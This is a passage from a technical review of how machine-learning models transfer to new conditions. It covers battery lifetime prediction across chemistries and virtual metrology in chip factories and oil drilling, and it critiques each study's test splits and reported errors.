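*BatteryLife* (Tan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 datasets covering 990 cells: 837 lithium-ion cells from laboratory tests, 95 zinc-ion cells, 31 sodium-ion cells and 27 large lithium-ion cells tested by their manufacturer, CALB. In random tests within each group, the best models had average errors of 17.9% for the laboratory lithium-ion cells, 14.0% for the industrial cells, 25.5% for sodium-ion and 51.5% for zinc-ion. The zinc-ion cells include 45 combinations of electrodes and electrolyte, with about two cells per combination.

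Tan and colleagues then separated test cells by whether their ageing condition had occurred in the training data. An ageing condition is a combination of materials, format, capacity, manufacturer, temperature, and charging and discharging protocols. Changing any of these creates a new condition, so a cell in an unseen condition may still have a chemistry that appeared in training. This is also true of the test cells in *BatteryMFormer* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of the whole ageing curve and uses only unseen conditions for testing.

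CPMLP, a simple network, was the best model on lithium-ion cells, with an error of 15.8% in seen conditions and 20.3% in unseen ones. On sodium-ion cells, the same design had an error of 19.2% in seen conditions and 39.7% in unseen ones. Always predicting the average life of the training cells gave an error of 40.4% over all the sodium-ion test cells, so CPMLP had almost no advantage in unseen conditions. The sodium-ion cells all had the same chemistry, format and temperature, and only the protocol varied. However, each test set had only about six sodium-ion cells. On industrial cells, one model even did better in unseen conditions than in seen ones.

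Tan and colleagues tested transfer between cell types by training CPMLP on the laboratory lithium-ion cells and applying it to the other three groups. They used the model unchanged, fine-tuned it on target cells, or aligned its features between source and target cells. The table compares the average percentage errors of these three approaches with those of CPMLP trained only on target cells.

| Target | Target cells only | Lithium-ion model, unchanged | Fine-tuned | Features aligned |
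|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc-ion | 55.8% | 315% | 56.2% | 75.2% |
| Sodium-ion | 27.4% | 412% | 28.6% | 64.1% |
| Industrial lithium-ion | 14.0% | 154% | 14.6% | 25.6% |

The unchanged model had no training data from zinc-ion or sodium-ion cells, and its predictions for them were very poor. Errors this large mean that it predicted lives several times too long, because an underestimate cannot be more than 100% too low. Part of the 154% error on industrial cells comes from a different definition of end of life. Few of those cells had fallen to 80% of their capacity, so Tan and colleagues set the end of life at 90% for them. The lithium-ion model had learned to predict the number of cycles to 80%, which is always larger.

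Fine-tuning removed most of the error, but the average error was no lower than with training on the target cells alone. Training first on about 500 lithium-ion cells therefore did not measurably improve CPMLP's average accuracy. The share of industrial cells with an error of at most 15% rose from 70% to 77%, but with so few test cells this is within the variation between runs.

### Pretrained models and the target data they use

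Pretraining means training a model on a large, varied collection of data before adapting it to a particular target. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), which shares several authors with BatteryLife, pretrains a different network on 13 lithium-ion datasets with 820 cells in 417 ageing conditions. The network contains many small sub-networks, and a written description of the cell determines which ones it uses. An LFP cell at 25 °C, for example, activates the sub-networks for LFP and for temperatures within 5 °C of that. Chemistry is therefore an input, like the activation energy in the Arrhenius example, but a chemistry absent from training is still outside the support.

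Without adaptation, PBT had an average error of 15.1% on held-out cells from the pretraining datasets, 22.7% lower than that of the best rival trained on the same data. Nearly half of the test conditions were new, and PBT's advantage was about the same on those. Adapting the model separately to 12 of the lithium-ion datasets lowered the error to 13.7%. These mixed-chemistry results show that pooling data helps with new combinations of familiar lithium-ion chemistries and protocols. The variety of the data also seems to matter. BatLiNet, an older transfer method, learned from LFP cells and had errors of at least 50% on six of these 12 datasets, but it improved on most of them when the researchers trained it on PBT's data instead.

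Without adaptation, PBT had high errors on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and industrial lithium-ion cells. After adaptation with cells of known lifetime from each target, its errors were 19.0%, 31.3% and 42.1% lower, respectively, than the best competing model's. The average reduction across all 15 targets was 24.8%, but pretraining had also included cells from 12 of them. These reductions are relative, so a 19% reduction would lower an error of 30% to about 24%.

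The adapted models used the training part of each target dataset. If that part was 60% of the cells, as in the pretraining datasets, it contained about 57 zinc-ion, 19 sodium-ion and 16 industrial cells. These are small numbers for machine learning, but a laboratory has to cycle each of those cells to the end of its life, and early prediction is meant to replace that long test.

It is also unclear how much of the gain on new cell types came from pretraining. Comparison networks given the same pretraining and adaptation sometimes did worse than when trained only on the target cells, an effect called negative transfer. No PBT was trained only on target cells for comparison, so the results cannot separate the benefit of lithium-ion data from that of the network's design. PBT also received a description of each cell, which the main comparison networks did not. Giving one of them these descriptions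 improved its accuracy on lithium-ion cells, but it remained less accurate than PBT. Pretraining may well provide a better starting point for a new chemistry, but it has not yet given accurate predictions for sodium-ion or zinc-ion cells without lifetime data from the same chemistry.

### Predictions without lifetimes from the target

In *Universal Battery Degradation Forecasting Driven by Foundation Model Across Diverse Chemistries*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 16 datasets and tested it on four others without further training. Its errors were comparable to those of models trained separately on each of the four datasets, and often lower. The four include unusually large cells, tiny coin cells and cells exposed to seasonal temperatures, so the test covers real changes in equipment and use. However, the study did not test the model on an unseen cathode family. The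 test cells have NMC, LFP and lithium cobalt oxide cathodes, all of which occur in the training data, and the study's sodium-ion and zinc-ion cells were also in the training data.

The task is also easier than predicting a lifetime from the first cycles, because the model forecasts capacity from earlier capacity values, which show how fast the cell has been ageing. If a cell loses 20% of its capacity evenly over 1,000 cycles, a forecast of no change over the next 100 cycles is off by at most 2 percentage points. A low error on this task therefore does not show that a model could predict the whole life of a new cell.

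Zhang and colleagues predicted whole battery lifetimes. They trained on public data from small cylindrical cells of 1.1 to 3.5 ampere-hours and tested on 123 pouch cells of 73 to 84 ampere-hours, including cells with silicon-based anodes and very high-nickel cathodes. They fitted a physical model of the cell to the first 50 cycles and used its 14 parameters, and the changes in them, as inputs instead of the raw voltage curves. The average error was 9.1% for individual cells and 6.4% for the averages of 37 groups of near-identical cells.

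These errors are far below BatteryLife's 154% for an unchanged model on large industrial cells. The comparison is not exact, because Zhang and colleagues used the same end-of-life threshold of 90% for training and test cells, which avoids one source of error in BatteryLife. They still had to build and briefly cycle the new cells. In a further experiment, a second model learned from the first model's predictions for 26 of the 37 groups, then predicted the other 11 from their cycling conditions alone, with an error of 7.4%.

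This is the best evidence that a lifetime model can transfer to new cell designs without lifetime data from those designs, but the new designs were all lithium-ion cells from one company's development work. Some of the eight pouch cell types differ only in production batch, so they cover fewer than eight chemistries.

### Chemistry, maker and protocol vary together

Public data make it hard to tell how much of a transfer error comes from chemistry. Of the 13 laboratory lithium-ion datasets in BatteryLife, 11 cover only one chemistry, nine cover only one temperature, and each covers only one cell format. Comparing LFP with NMC therefore usually means comparing different laboratories, makers and protocols as well. If one laboratory charges its LFP cells quickly and another charges its NMC cells slowly, nobody can tell from those data whether a difference in ageing comes from chemistry or charging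 speed.

The data for *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* also contain little repetition. Of the 532 ageing conditions, 418 have only one cell, so nobody can separate the effect of those conditions from the ordinary variation between cells of the same type.

A change of protocol alone can cause a large error, as with BatteryLife's sodium-ion cells. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) reports a similar but smaller effect for NMC cells with graphite anodes. The average error was 15.1% for cells from the training distribution and 21.8% for cells outside it, even though the 21.8% comes from a different model that extrapolated better than the one that gave 15.1%.

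A cell can also fall outside a model's training range even when it is the same type as the training cells. Lim and See used 138 LFP cells of one commercial type, fast-charged under various protocols in chambers at 30 °C. One of their 14 test cells fell to 90% of its original capacity after 100 cycles, while the fastest-ageing training cell took 214. Every method they compared had a higher error on this cell. They split the cells so that the training and test sets both included deep degradation, but this did not ensure that the training set covered every speed of ageing.

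A better test of transfer across chemistries would withhold one cathode chemistry from training while keeping the maker, format and protocol the same. One public dataset comes fairly close, with 50 cells of three chemistries in one format, tested at three temperatures under 23 protocols. But each chemistry is a different commercial product, so the maker and design change along with the chemistry. The Argonne cells avoid part of this problem because one facility made them all, but their voltage limits, electrolytes and cycling procedures varied.

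## Production data from chip factories

Chip factories run the same recipe in several chambers of the same design and measure some of the wafers from each. Their data therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of a single factor, the equipment, than public battery data, in which the chemistry usually changes together with the maker and the test protocol.

### Why identical chambers differ

A chamber's condition changes as it processes wafers. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses the public Bosch dataset of fewer than 100 etched wafers, which were processed in lots of ten with no chamber cleaning within a lot. Every wafer had the same etch target, but the chamber's condition drifted from the first wafer of a lot to the last. A data file that lists only the recipe and the chamber would miss this drift, because all ten wafers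 in a lot would have the same entry.

Replacing worn parts also changes the process. Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) flattens a rotating wafer by pressing it against a pad covered in abrasive slurry. The pad, the ring that holds the wafer and the conditioner that refreshes the pad all wear out. Breidung, Rothe and colleagues (2025), in *Process data-driven machine learning for non-uniformity prediction*, studied production tools at the chip maker Infineon. Their analysis suggests that polishing is less even while new parts break in, so a tool may do worse just after maintenance than just before it.

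Sensors drift out of calibration, and factories upgrade some tools before others. Bharadwaja, Jandial and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, add that tools age differently when they run different mixes of recipes. Two tools that were identical when they left the supplier can therefore come to differ. Factories also buy tools for the same step from different suppliers, and these may have different sensors.

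### How engineers match tools

The most direct way to match tools is to compare measurements of their wafers, for example by testing whether the film thicknesses from two chambers have the same average and spread. Factories measure only some wafers, at critical steps, so a small difference can take a long time to detect. Engineers therefore also compare sensor data, often against a "golden" reference chamber known to work well. Bharadwaja and colleagues at Samsung consider such a reference hard to obtain on a commercial production line.

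One of their methods does not need it. For each sensor, the method pools summaries of the readings from all the tools and sorts them into clusters of similar values. The largest cluster becomes the reference, and the sensor's difference score for a tool increases with the distance of that tool's readings from the cluster's centre. In one illustration, seven tools form the main cluster, three form a second, and each remaining tool has its own.

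They tested the scores against two other properties of the same sensor data. The best score for single sensors had a correlation above 0.95 with the variance of the readings and above 0.5 with the number of separate peaks in their distribution. These correlations confirm that the score responds to inconsistent readings, but provide little evidence about whether the flagged tools produce different wafers.

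Feedback control is one reason sensor traces from two chambers can match even when the actual conditions differ. Suppose a controller in each chamber adjusts the heater until the thermometer reads 360 K, but the second chamber's thermometer reads 5 K low. Both temperature traces settle at 360 K, although the second chamber is really at 365 K because its controller has compensated for the low reading with extra heat. The second chamber's heater may draw more power, which would reveal the difference if the factory records it.

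Two chambers can also produce the same wafers with different valve positions. If one chamber's gas line is partly blocked, a controller can open the valve further to keep the flow where it should be. A model needs measured wafers from both chambers to learn which differences to ignore.

### Thirteen runs of one phototransistor

Amirabgir and colleagues provide the clearest public measurement of how much can change between runs on one production line. They studied a silicon phototransistor, which detects light and amplifies the resulting current. The amplification factor, or gain, ranged from 644 to 1,445 in their wafers. A run takes months, so even a rough forecast of the gain would help an engineer choose a recipe.

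Each wafer has more than 20,000 devices, and the outcome to predict is their median gain. The main analysis covers 260 wafers from 13 runs. A second version covers 285 wafers from 14 runs, with one run's missing resistivity filled in using an average from the others. The recipe inputs, each with a single value per run, are the thickness of an oxide layer, the dose of phosphorus implanted in the device, and the average and spread of the resulting electrical resistivity. The two resistivity values are measured during production, so this "recipe" already contains some information about how the run went.

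In the 13-run version, the variance was 7,987 between runs and 6,893 within them, so 54% of the total was between runs. In the 14-run version, the share was 50%. Amirabgir and colleagues tested how well a model predicts a new run by withholding each run in turn and training on the rest.

| Model | Inputs | R², 13 runs | R², 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Recipe | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Linear | Recipe and wafer's place in the run | 0.11 | 0.16 |
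| Random forest | Recipe and wafer's place in the run | −0.28 | −0.22 |

With 13 runs, the better linear model had a typical error of about 115 units of gain, compared with about 122 for always predicting the average. The more flexible random forest did worse than predicting the average, probably because it learned peculiarities of the training runs that the withheld run didn't share.

Because the implant dose had only three settings, at least 11 of the 13 withheld runs used a dose that also appeared in the training data. The tests therefore did not cover very unusual recipes.

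### The limit on a recipe-only model

A model that sees only the recipe has to predict the same gain for every wafer in a run. Let mᵢ be the true average gain of run i and rᵢ the model's prediction for it. If W is the variance within runs, the mean squared error is

W + average of (mᵢ − rᵢ)²

The second term is zero when the model predicts every run's average perfectly, but W remains. Dividing by the total variance, with B for the variance between runs, gives

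R² ≤ B/(B + W) = 7,987/(7,987 + 6,893) = 0.54

As long as all wafers in a run have the same inputs, a different algorithm cannot raise this limit, but more data from each wafer's own processing could.

The limit doesn't explain why the recipe-only model scored 0.06, or about 12% of the variance between runs. Either the recipe has little influence on the differences between runs, or 12 training runs are too few for the model to learn it. Amirabgir and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data can't exclude the second. When they fitted a model to all 13 runs together, higher doses and thicker oxide were associated with higher gain, as expected from device physics. However, a good fit to so few runs is weak evidence, because four columns of random numbers would on average account for a third of the variance among 13 run averages.

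The share of variance between runs is uncertain. Amirabgir and colleagues resampled whole runs 2,000 times and obtained a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.74. If the share is near the lower end, the runs hardly differ and the recipe could explain almost nothing, but if it is near the upper end, a model that fully captured the recipe's effects could predict quite well. The data include 8.6 million measurements of single devices, but these don't narrow the interval much because they all come from the same 13 runs. All the runs made the same kind of device at one research facility, so the 54% may not hold for a high-volume factory.

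### A position effect that reverses

Wafers from the same run share a recipe but differ in their position in the sequence. Gain rose along the sequence in one run (rank correlation +0.89) and fell in three others (−0.83, −0.72 and −0.81). This resembles the two-chamber example from learning theory, in which the same input had opposite effects, although the remaining runs had weaker trends.

Fitting one slope to all the runs gives a loss of 3.7 units of gain per wafer, or about 90 units over a run of 25. The slope is statistically significant, but it would make predictions worse for the run in which gain rose. Including a wafer's position in the run therefore had a small and uncertain benefit on unseen runs, adding 0.046 to R² (95% interval −0.018 to 0.197).

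The cause is unknown because nobody recorded how the wafers were loaded into the furnace. If technicians sometimes loaded them in reverse order, a single physical effect could produce both signs, and a model could predict the effect if the load order were recorded and used as an input. Amirabgir and colleagues plan to recommend keeping such records.

Poor record-keeping may also have merged two runs into one. One batch had 45 wafers, about twice the usual number, and a weak positive correlation of 0.25 between position and gain. When Amirabgir and colleagues restarted the count at the 26th wafer, the correlation became −0.47. Because a standard cassette holds about 25 wafers, they concluded that the batch was probably two consecutive loads recorded under one number. The figures above treat it as two runs. The average gain also jumps at the 26th wafer, but a jump that large would occur by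 chance in about one in six such sequences.

### Known and unseen runs

Amirabgir and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a standard deviation. Its inputs were the dose, the average resistivity and the oxide thickness. When test wafers came from the same runs as training wafers, R² was 0.50 with 13 runs and 0.45 with 14.

The first score is close to the limit of 0.54, which is suspicious because the model predicted new runs badly. The model's inputs are constant within a run, so it could score well by identifying the run, without learning how the dose affects gain.

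On unseen runs, the average R² was −1.79 with 13 runs and −1.69 with 14. These figures look worse than they are, because the study calculated R² separately for each run and then averaged. The comparison is then with the run's own average gain, which nobody knows in advance. If all runs had the same spread, always predicting the overall average would score

1 − (B + W)/W = −1.16

The linear model that included position scored −1.22 by the same method, so it was roughly as good as predicting a constant. The Gaussian process was probably somewhat worse.

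The predicted standard deviations only partly protect an engineer from inaccurate predictions. The study labels a prediction "high trust" when similar recipes occur in the training data. A new run under a familiar recipe would get that label even if its average gain turned out to be unusual. Amirabgir and colleagues state that the labels compare regions of recipe space and do not guarantee a particular accuracy.

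Measuring a wafer from the new run would help more than any of these models did. If the variances above are right and the run averages are normally distributed, the best combination of one measured wafer and the overall average predicts the remaining wafers with an R² of about 0.29. Three measured wafers raise it to 0.42. For the phototransistor, the measurement comes too late to improve the recipe, because the gain can't be measured until the run is finished. In an etch process, the factory gets measurements while production continues, so it can keep correcting the model.

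### Updating a model after every wafer

Choi and colleagues, from Samsung and two Korean universities, tested continual correction on the two etching datasets of 899 and 5,798 wafers. Their method, GRAPE, starts with a linear model trained on the earliest wafers. GRAPE keeps this model fixed, adds two corrections to its prediction, and updates the corrections each time a true measurement arrives.

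The first correction deals with sensors whose relation to the outcome has changed. It selects the features that were most strongly correlated with the linear model's errors in training, and gives each a weight that starts at zero. After a wafer with features z and a prediction error e, the weights w become

w + ηez/(‖z‖² + λ)

Here η sets the step size and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If λ is ignored, this update would reduce the error on an identical wafer by the fraction η. Wafers with similar features get a similar correction.

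The second correction is an offset for the machine. GRAPE keeps running averages of the errors that remain after the first correction, at four levels: all wafers, the tool, the chamber, and the pair of tool and chamber. Each new error r changes an average μ to (1 − α)μ + αr, so recent wafers count for more. A level with n measured wafers gets a weight proportional to n/(n + n₀), where n₀ is a constant. If n₀ is 10, a chamber with two measured wafers has a weight of 0.17 before scaling, and one with 90 has a weight of 0.9. The offset for a new chamber therefore starts close to the average for the other levels and depends more on the chamber's own errors as more of its wafers are measured. Another term responds to sudden large shifts by adding half of each new error.

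The table lists R² on the final blind test, which covers the latest 60% of the wafers.

| Method | 899 wafers | 5,798 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, fixed | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Transformer, fixed | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Linear model, refitted to recent wafers | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| AdaOTP, an earlier updating method | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GRAPE without the offset | −0.44 | −0.59 |
| GRAPE | 0.96 | 0.21 |

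Without the offset, GRAPE hardly improved on the fixed linear model. So on both datasets, most of its advantage came from tracking recent prediction errors, and little from relearning how to interpret the sensor readings.

The score of 0.96 also depends on an abrupt change in the measured dimension in the first dataset. On the 10% of wafers just before the final test, GRAPE had an error of 0.165 and an R² of only 0.19. In the final test, the error rose to 0.210, but R² was far higher because the outcomes varied much more. Their standard deviation, calculated from the published scores, rose from about 0.18 to 1.03. A method that adjusts to the new level explains most of that variance, even if it can't predict the differences between individual wafers.

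Repeating the last measured value might have done almost as well. If wafers scatter independently around the current level with a standard deviation of 0.18, this rule would have an error of about 0.26 and an R² of 0.94 without any sensor data. The study doesn't make this comparison, so it is unclear how much the sensor data contributed. On the second dataset, where the outcomes changed more gradually, the best method reduced the typical error by only 11% compared with always predicting the test wafers' average.

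Results from the earlier period also didn't show which version would cope better with the abrupt change. When Choi and colleagues replaced the linear base model with a small neural network, both versions had an R² of 0.19 before the final test. In the final test, the linear version reached 0.96 and the neural network version 0.49.

The test also supplied each wafer's true measurement straight after its prediction. Factories seldom have this information, and one that did would have little use for virtual metrology. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) explains that the cost and limited capacity of measuring equipment often prevent factories from measuring every wafer. A correction that halves the error with each measurement needs five measurements to remove 97% of a sudden shift. If the factory measures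 one wafer in 25, it processes 125 wafers in that time, and more if results arrive late.

One response is to measure wafers when the model's predictions are uncertain instead of at fixed intervals. Han, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods*, using a Gaussian process that updates as measurements arrive. On a public polishing dataset, the method followed drift and sudden shifts with fewer measurements. It relies on the uncertainty rising when the process changes, but a control loop that keeps the sensor readings constant could prevent that.

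### Polishing many products on two tools

The Infineon data are much larger than the phototransistor data and cover more products. Breidung and colleagues collected 13,675 wafer runs over 13 months from two polishing tools, covering more than 30 products. They predicted the removal rate, the thickness of material removed per second, at 17 places on each wafer. Their model was a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It had an average R² of 0.89 in cross-validation on the first 80% of the data and scored 0.86 on the last 20%, so it lost little accuracy over time.

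Part of this accuracy may come from arithmetic, because the removal rate is the thickness removed divided by the polishing time, and the polishing time is one of the model's inputs. The tool stops when an optical sensor detects that enough material has gone. If it always removed 500 nanometres, the time alone would determine the rate. The polishing time also reflects the state of the tool, because a worn pad takes longer to reach the same end point.

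Breidung and colleagues consider the model good enough to replace measurements after polishing. Industry limits allow the removal rate to deviate by ±0.3 to ±0.8 nanometres per second, depending on the layer and chip type. In the later data, 5% of the predictions were off by more than 0.37 nanometres per second and 1% by more than 0.57. These errors may be acceptable under the loosest limit, but more than 5% of the predictions were off by more than the tightest limit allows. A separate model for the evenness of polishing reached an R² of 0.72 on the later wafers, which Breidung and colleagues judged too low for production.

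The test wafers were later than the training wafers, but the products were familiar. Products polish at different speeds because their surface patterns differ, and the model receives this information as a product factor:

product factor = removal rate of a blank wafer / removal rate of the product

If blank wafers lose 6 nanometres per second and a product loses 5, the product's factor is 1.2. The factors differed clearly between products and slightly but consistently between the two tools, so each tool needs its own calibration. The factors showed no drift over the 13 months.

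A product without a history has no factor, and Breidung and colleagues state that the method does not directly generalise to such products. They tested the effect of a poor estimate by changing the factors in the test data while keeping the model fixed. Factors that were too low reduced accuracy moderately, but R² fell below 0.5 when they were more than 10% too high. The experiment tested only errors in the factor, and a new product could also differ in ways the factor doesn't capture.

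Their data also indicate how much calibration a new product needs. The factor varied by 3–5% from lot to lot, so an estimate from one lot would usually be close enough but could occasionally be almost 10% too high. If lots vary independently, averaging the estimates from four lots halves the typical error.

Results on the public polishing dataset, released for a 2016 data competition, are harder to interpret. Breidung and colleagues note that studies typically split its 2,398 wafer runs at random into training and test sets. Some of those studies found that the most important inputs were counters of how long parts such as the pad conditioner had been in use. These counters rise with every wafer, so they indicate when each one was polished. After a random split, a model can therefore estimate a test wafer's removal rate from the rates of wafers polished just before and after it, but it can't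 do this for next month's wafers. Using neighbouring runs can be legitimate, although a factory can use only those it has already measured. *Enhanced Virtual Metrology on Chemical Mechanical Planarization Process*, by Di, Jia and Lee, deliberately combines the influence of neighbouring runs with a physical description of polishing.

### Tests on a new recipe or chamber

Few public studies of production data withhold a whole recipe or chamber and then test a model on it without first adapting the model to measurements from it. More often, they withhold runs, lots or later wafers, so most of the test conditions also appear in the training data.

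Li and colleagues tested TabPFN-3.5, a network pretrained on artificial tables of data, on six production conditions. They kept its weights fixed and, for each condition, gave it measured wafers from other lots as examples. Its mean absolute error ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. Always predicting the average gives 80% for normally distributed outcomes, so the network was much better than a constant in the easiest condition and only slightly better in the hardest.

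The model had the lowest error of the nine tested in every condition, though on the etching data it beat the next best by just 0.2%. One set of weights can thus serve diffusion, etching and film deposition, which saves a factory much of the work of maintaining separate models. The factory still has to measure wafers, because each condition supplied between 241 and 1,226 of them. Li and colleagues cite a fourfold rise in error on an etching line that introduced a new product, which is still one of the few published figures for a model applied to a product it had not been trained on.

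*Optimizing Product Quality Prediction in Smart Manufacturing Through Parameter Transfer Learning* (2025) tests transfer across recipes and factories, using data from the disk-drive maker Seagate. The models predict whether a wafer passes inspection. They train first on data from another recipe or factory and then on data from the target, so the results measure how much the earlier training helps. Transfer between factories raised the detection rate for faulty wafers by 29% in one of five recipe groups and lowered it in two others. Transfer between recipes raised one group's detection rate from 55% to 82%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 3.4% to 9.9%. If 200 of 10,000 wafers were faulty, that would mean about 55 more faulty wafers detected and about 640 more false alarms.

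Other researchers have used adversarial feature alignment to match equipment, as in *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023). The evidence on transfer to a new etch chemistry is mainly expert opinion. *Deep Learning Regression of VLSI Plasma Etch Metrology* (2019) calls it unreasonable to expect a single network to generalise beyond the chemistry it was trained on, because there are so many combinations of gases and materials. The results on withheld reaction types make this plausible, but it has not been properly tested on production data.

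### What confidentiality prevents

Chip makers guard their recipes because a competitor could use them to learn how to make a product. Breidung and colleagues could not share any of their raw data. Choi and colleagues released features calculated from the sensor signals, with the names removed, but not the signals themselves. Bharadwaja and colleagues describe their raw sensor data as proprietary.

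Outsiders therefore can't check the published scores with a stricter split. They can't withhold a chamber or recipe if the dataset doesn't identify which one was used for each wafer. Removing sensor names also makes it difficult to build physical knowledge into a model, since a researcher can't apply a rate law without knowing which column is a temperature. Companies also choose which results to publish, so failures on new equipment may be under-reported, as failed reactions are in chemistry.

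Amirabgir and colleagues partly solved the confidentiality problem by dividing each recipe value by a secret reference value, which hides the actual doses and thicknesses but preserves their ratios. Their models give the same results on the altered data, and the released data identify each wafer's run, so anyone can repeat the test on unseen runs. Combining these data with another facility's would be harder, because a dose of 1.07 means 7% above the secret reference, and the other facility would have a different reference.

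## Experiments that adapt a model with little data from the new setting

When a factory adds a chamber or introduces a product, its engineers usually have an old model and a little new data. Adaptation methods need anywhere from none of that data to a few measured outcomes. Studies often compare an adapted model only with the unadapted one. But an engineer with a few measured outcomes could more simply train a new model on them alone, or keep the old model and subtract its average error from its predictions.

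The second option is easy to analyse. Suppose the old model's errors in the target have an average of b and a standard deviation of s around that average. Its mean squared error is then b² + s². If the engineer estimates b from n independent measurements and subtracts the estimate, the mean squared error becomes

s²(1 + 1/n)

The correction therefore helps on average once n exceeds s²/b². Two measurements are enough if b equals s, and ten are needed if b is a third of s.

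### Training on several oil wells

Yahia and colleagues tested models on oil wells that supplied no data for training. The models predict the stick-slip index, which measures how unevenly the drill bit turns. It is the difference between the bit's highest and lowest rotation speeds over 60 seconds, divided by the mean. Sensors near the bit can measure this, but they are expensive, and their detailed data normally become available only after drilling. The models therefore use five surface readings, taken every second: torque, weight on the bit, drilling speed, fluid flow and rotation speed.

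The training data came from six wells in four fields, and the test data from three wells in two other fields. All the training wells ended in a horizontal section, but two of the test wells were vertical.

The adversarial version aligns features as described in the theory section, but it aligns the training wells with one another because the target is unknown. Yahia and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimisation. By the earlier count for linear features, six training wells can rule out at most five dimensions of false stability.

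The researchers calculated the errors in the table after stretching or compressing the time axis to match the predicted and true curves, so small timing differences hardly affect the errors. For the last two columns, they fine-tuned the networks on the first 10% of each test well's labelled data.

| Test well | Plain network | Adversarial | Invariant | Plain, fine-tuned | Adversarial, fine-tuned |
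|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.088 |

Adversarial training reduced the error by 9–13% without any data from the test wells. Part of this reduction may come from tuning, because the researchers used the adversarial model to search for the number of layers and the regularisation. The improvement was much larger for severe vibration, where the detection rate rose from 20% to 60%. The plain network had classified most of the severe cases one level too low, so a lower alarm threshold might also have caught many of them, though with more false alarms.

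Labels helped more than adversarial training on two of the three wells, where the fine-tuned plain network beat the adversarial network that was not fine-tuned. But 10% of a well is a lot of data, about 2,200 to 45,000 one-minute sequences, and the study did not train a model on those sequences alone. The errors before fine-tuning match those for the whole wells. If the errors after fine-tuning also cover the whole wells, they include the data used for fine-tuning, which could explain much of the small gain on the third well.

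Some errors would remain after any adaptation because the inputs do not contain the information needed to predict the index. In one horizontal section, friction had damped the vibration before it reached the surface, so the surface torque looked the same as it would have without vibration. The adversarial model predicted an index of 0.14, but the true value was 0.87.

### Aligning two etch chambers

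Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Infineon and the University of Padua developed a way to use one chamber's model in another. Gentner and colleagues described the first version, which has three networks. The predictor learns to estimate layer thickness from the first chamber's sensor curves and then stays fixed. The aligner converts the second chamber's curves into ones that should resemble the first's. The discriminator scores each curve and learns to maximize the difference between the average scores of real first-chamber curves and converted ones.

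Training updates the discriminator about 20 times for each update of the aligner, which learns to reduce the difference in scores. That difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means of 0.6 and 0.2, the distance is 0.4. The aligner outputs ordinary sensor curves, so an engineer can plot them and see what it changed.

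Gentner and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the inputs shifted but the outcomes did not. The shift made the predictor's error about ten times as large, and alignment largely corrected it. Removing the shift was correct here because the outcomes had not changed. The two real etch chambers seemed to be a similar case. Three sensors read differently, but wafer measurements showed about the same distribution of layer thicknesses in both chambers. For the real data, Gentner and colleagues showed that alignment made the sensor curves similar, but they did not report the prediction error.

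Dalla Zuanna, Gentner and Susto (2023), in *Deep Learning-based Sequence Modeling for Advanced Process Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reported results of alignment for two identical etch tools that ran in parallel for two years. Each wafer had curves from 33 sensors. A thickness predictor trained on one tool had an R² of 0.82 on that tool and −0.57 on the other. Alignment raised the R² on the other tool to 0.39 and cut the mean absolute error there from 0.227 to 0.118, with thickness scaled from 0 to 1.

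The study also lists the explained variance, which is R² calculated after removing the average error. This shows how well a constant correction would have worked on the same test wafers.

| Predictor | R² before alignment | R² with a constant correction | R² after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional network | −0.57 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
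| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Subtracting a constant would have worked better than alignment for two of the three predictors, and almost as well for the LSTM. Before alignment, the original predictor was off by an average of 1.1 standard deviations in one direction, but it still tracked the differences between wafers fairly well. Alignment corrected most of the offset but made the predictor worse at tracking those differences, and its explained variance fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

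The constant in the table comes from the test wafers, so a factory would have to estimate it. By the formula above, one measured wafer would give the original predictor an expected R² of about 0.48, which is better than alignment, and ten would give 0.71. This assumes that the errors are independent and the offset is stable. If the tool drifts, the factory needs to keep updating the offset, as in the wafer-by-wafer corrections in the previous section.

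The alignment also seems to have used far more than ten labels. The aligner's training objective includes the predictor's error as well as the discriminator's score. The predictor is fixed and only wafers from the second tool pass through the aligner, so the predictor's error can guide the aligner only if those wafers have measured thicknesses. The training set included 968 wafers from the second tool. The two newer predictors worked best when their error had 4 to 10 times the weight of the discriminator's score. These results are therefore weak evidence for adaptation from sensor readings alone.

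### Machines with different sensors

A constant correction is impossible if the old model can't take the new machine's data as input. *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* extended the method to two types of etching machine from the same vendor. Infineon had moved a recipe from the older type to the newer one. After constant and noisy signals were removed, the older type had 33 sensor curves per wafer for about 10,000 wafers, and the newer type had 49 per wafer for about 6,000.

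The extended method has two aligners, one for each direction, each with its own discriminator. Converting a wafer's curves to the other machine's format and back must approximately reproduce the original curves. Without this requirement, an aligner could give every wafer the same plausible curves and lose the differences that matter for thickness.

The study compared this method with simpler ones that reduce each machine's sensor readings to ten principal components, weighted sums that keep as much of the variance as possible. The table lists mean absolute errors on the newer machine, again with thickness scaled from 0 to 1.

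| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Older machine's model, components not aligned | 0.33 |
| Older machine's model, adversarial alignment | 0.131 |
| One model for both machines, linear alignment of components | 0.13 |
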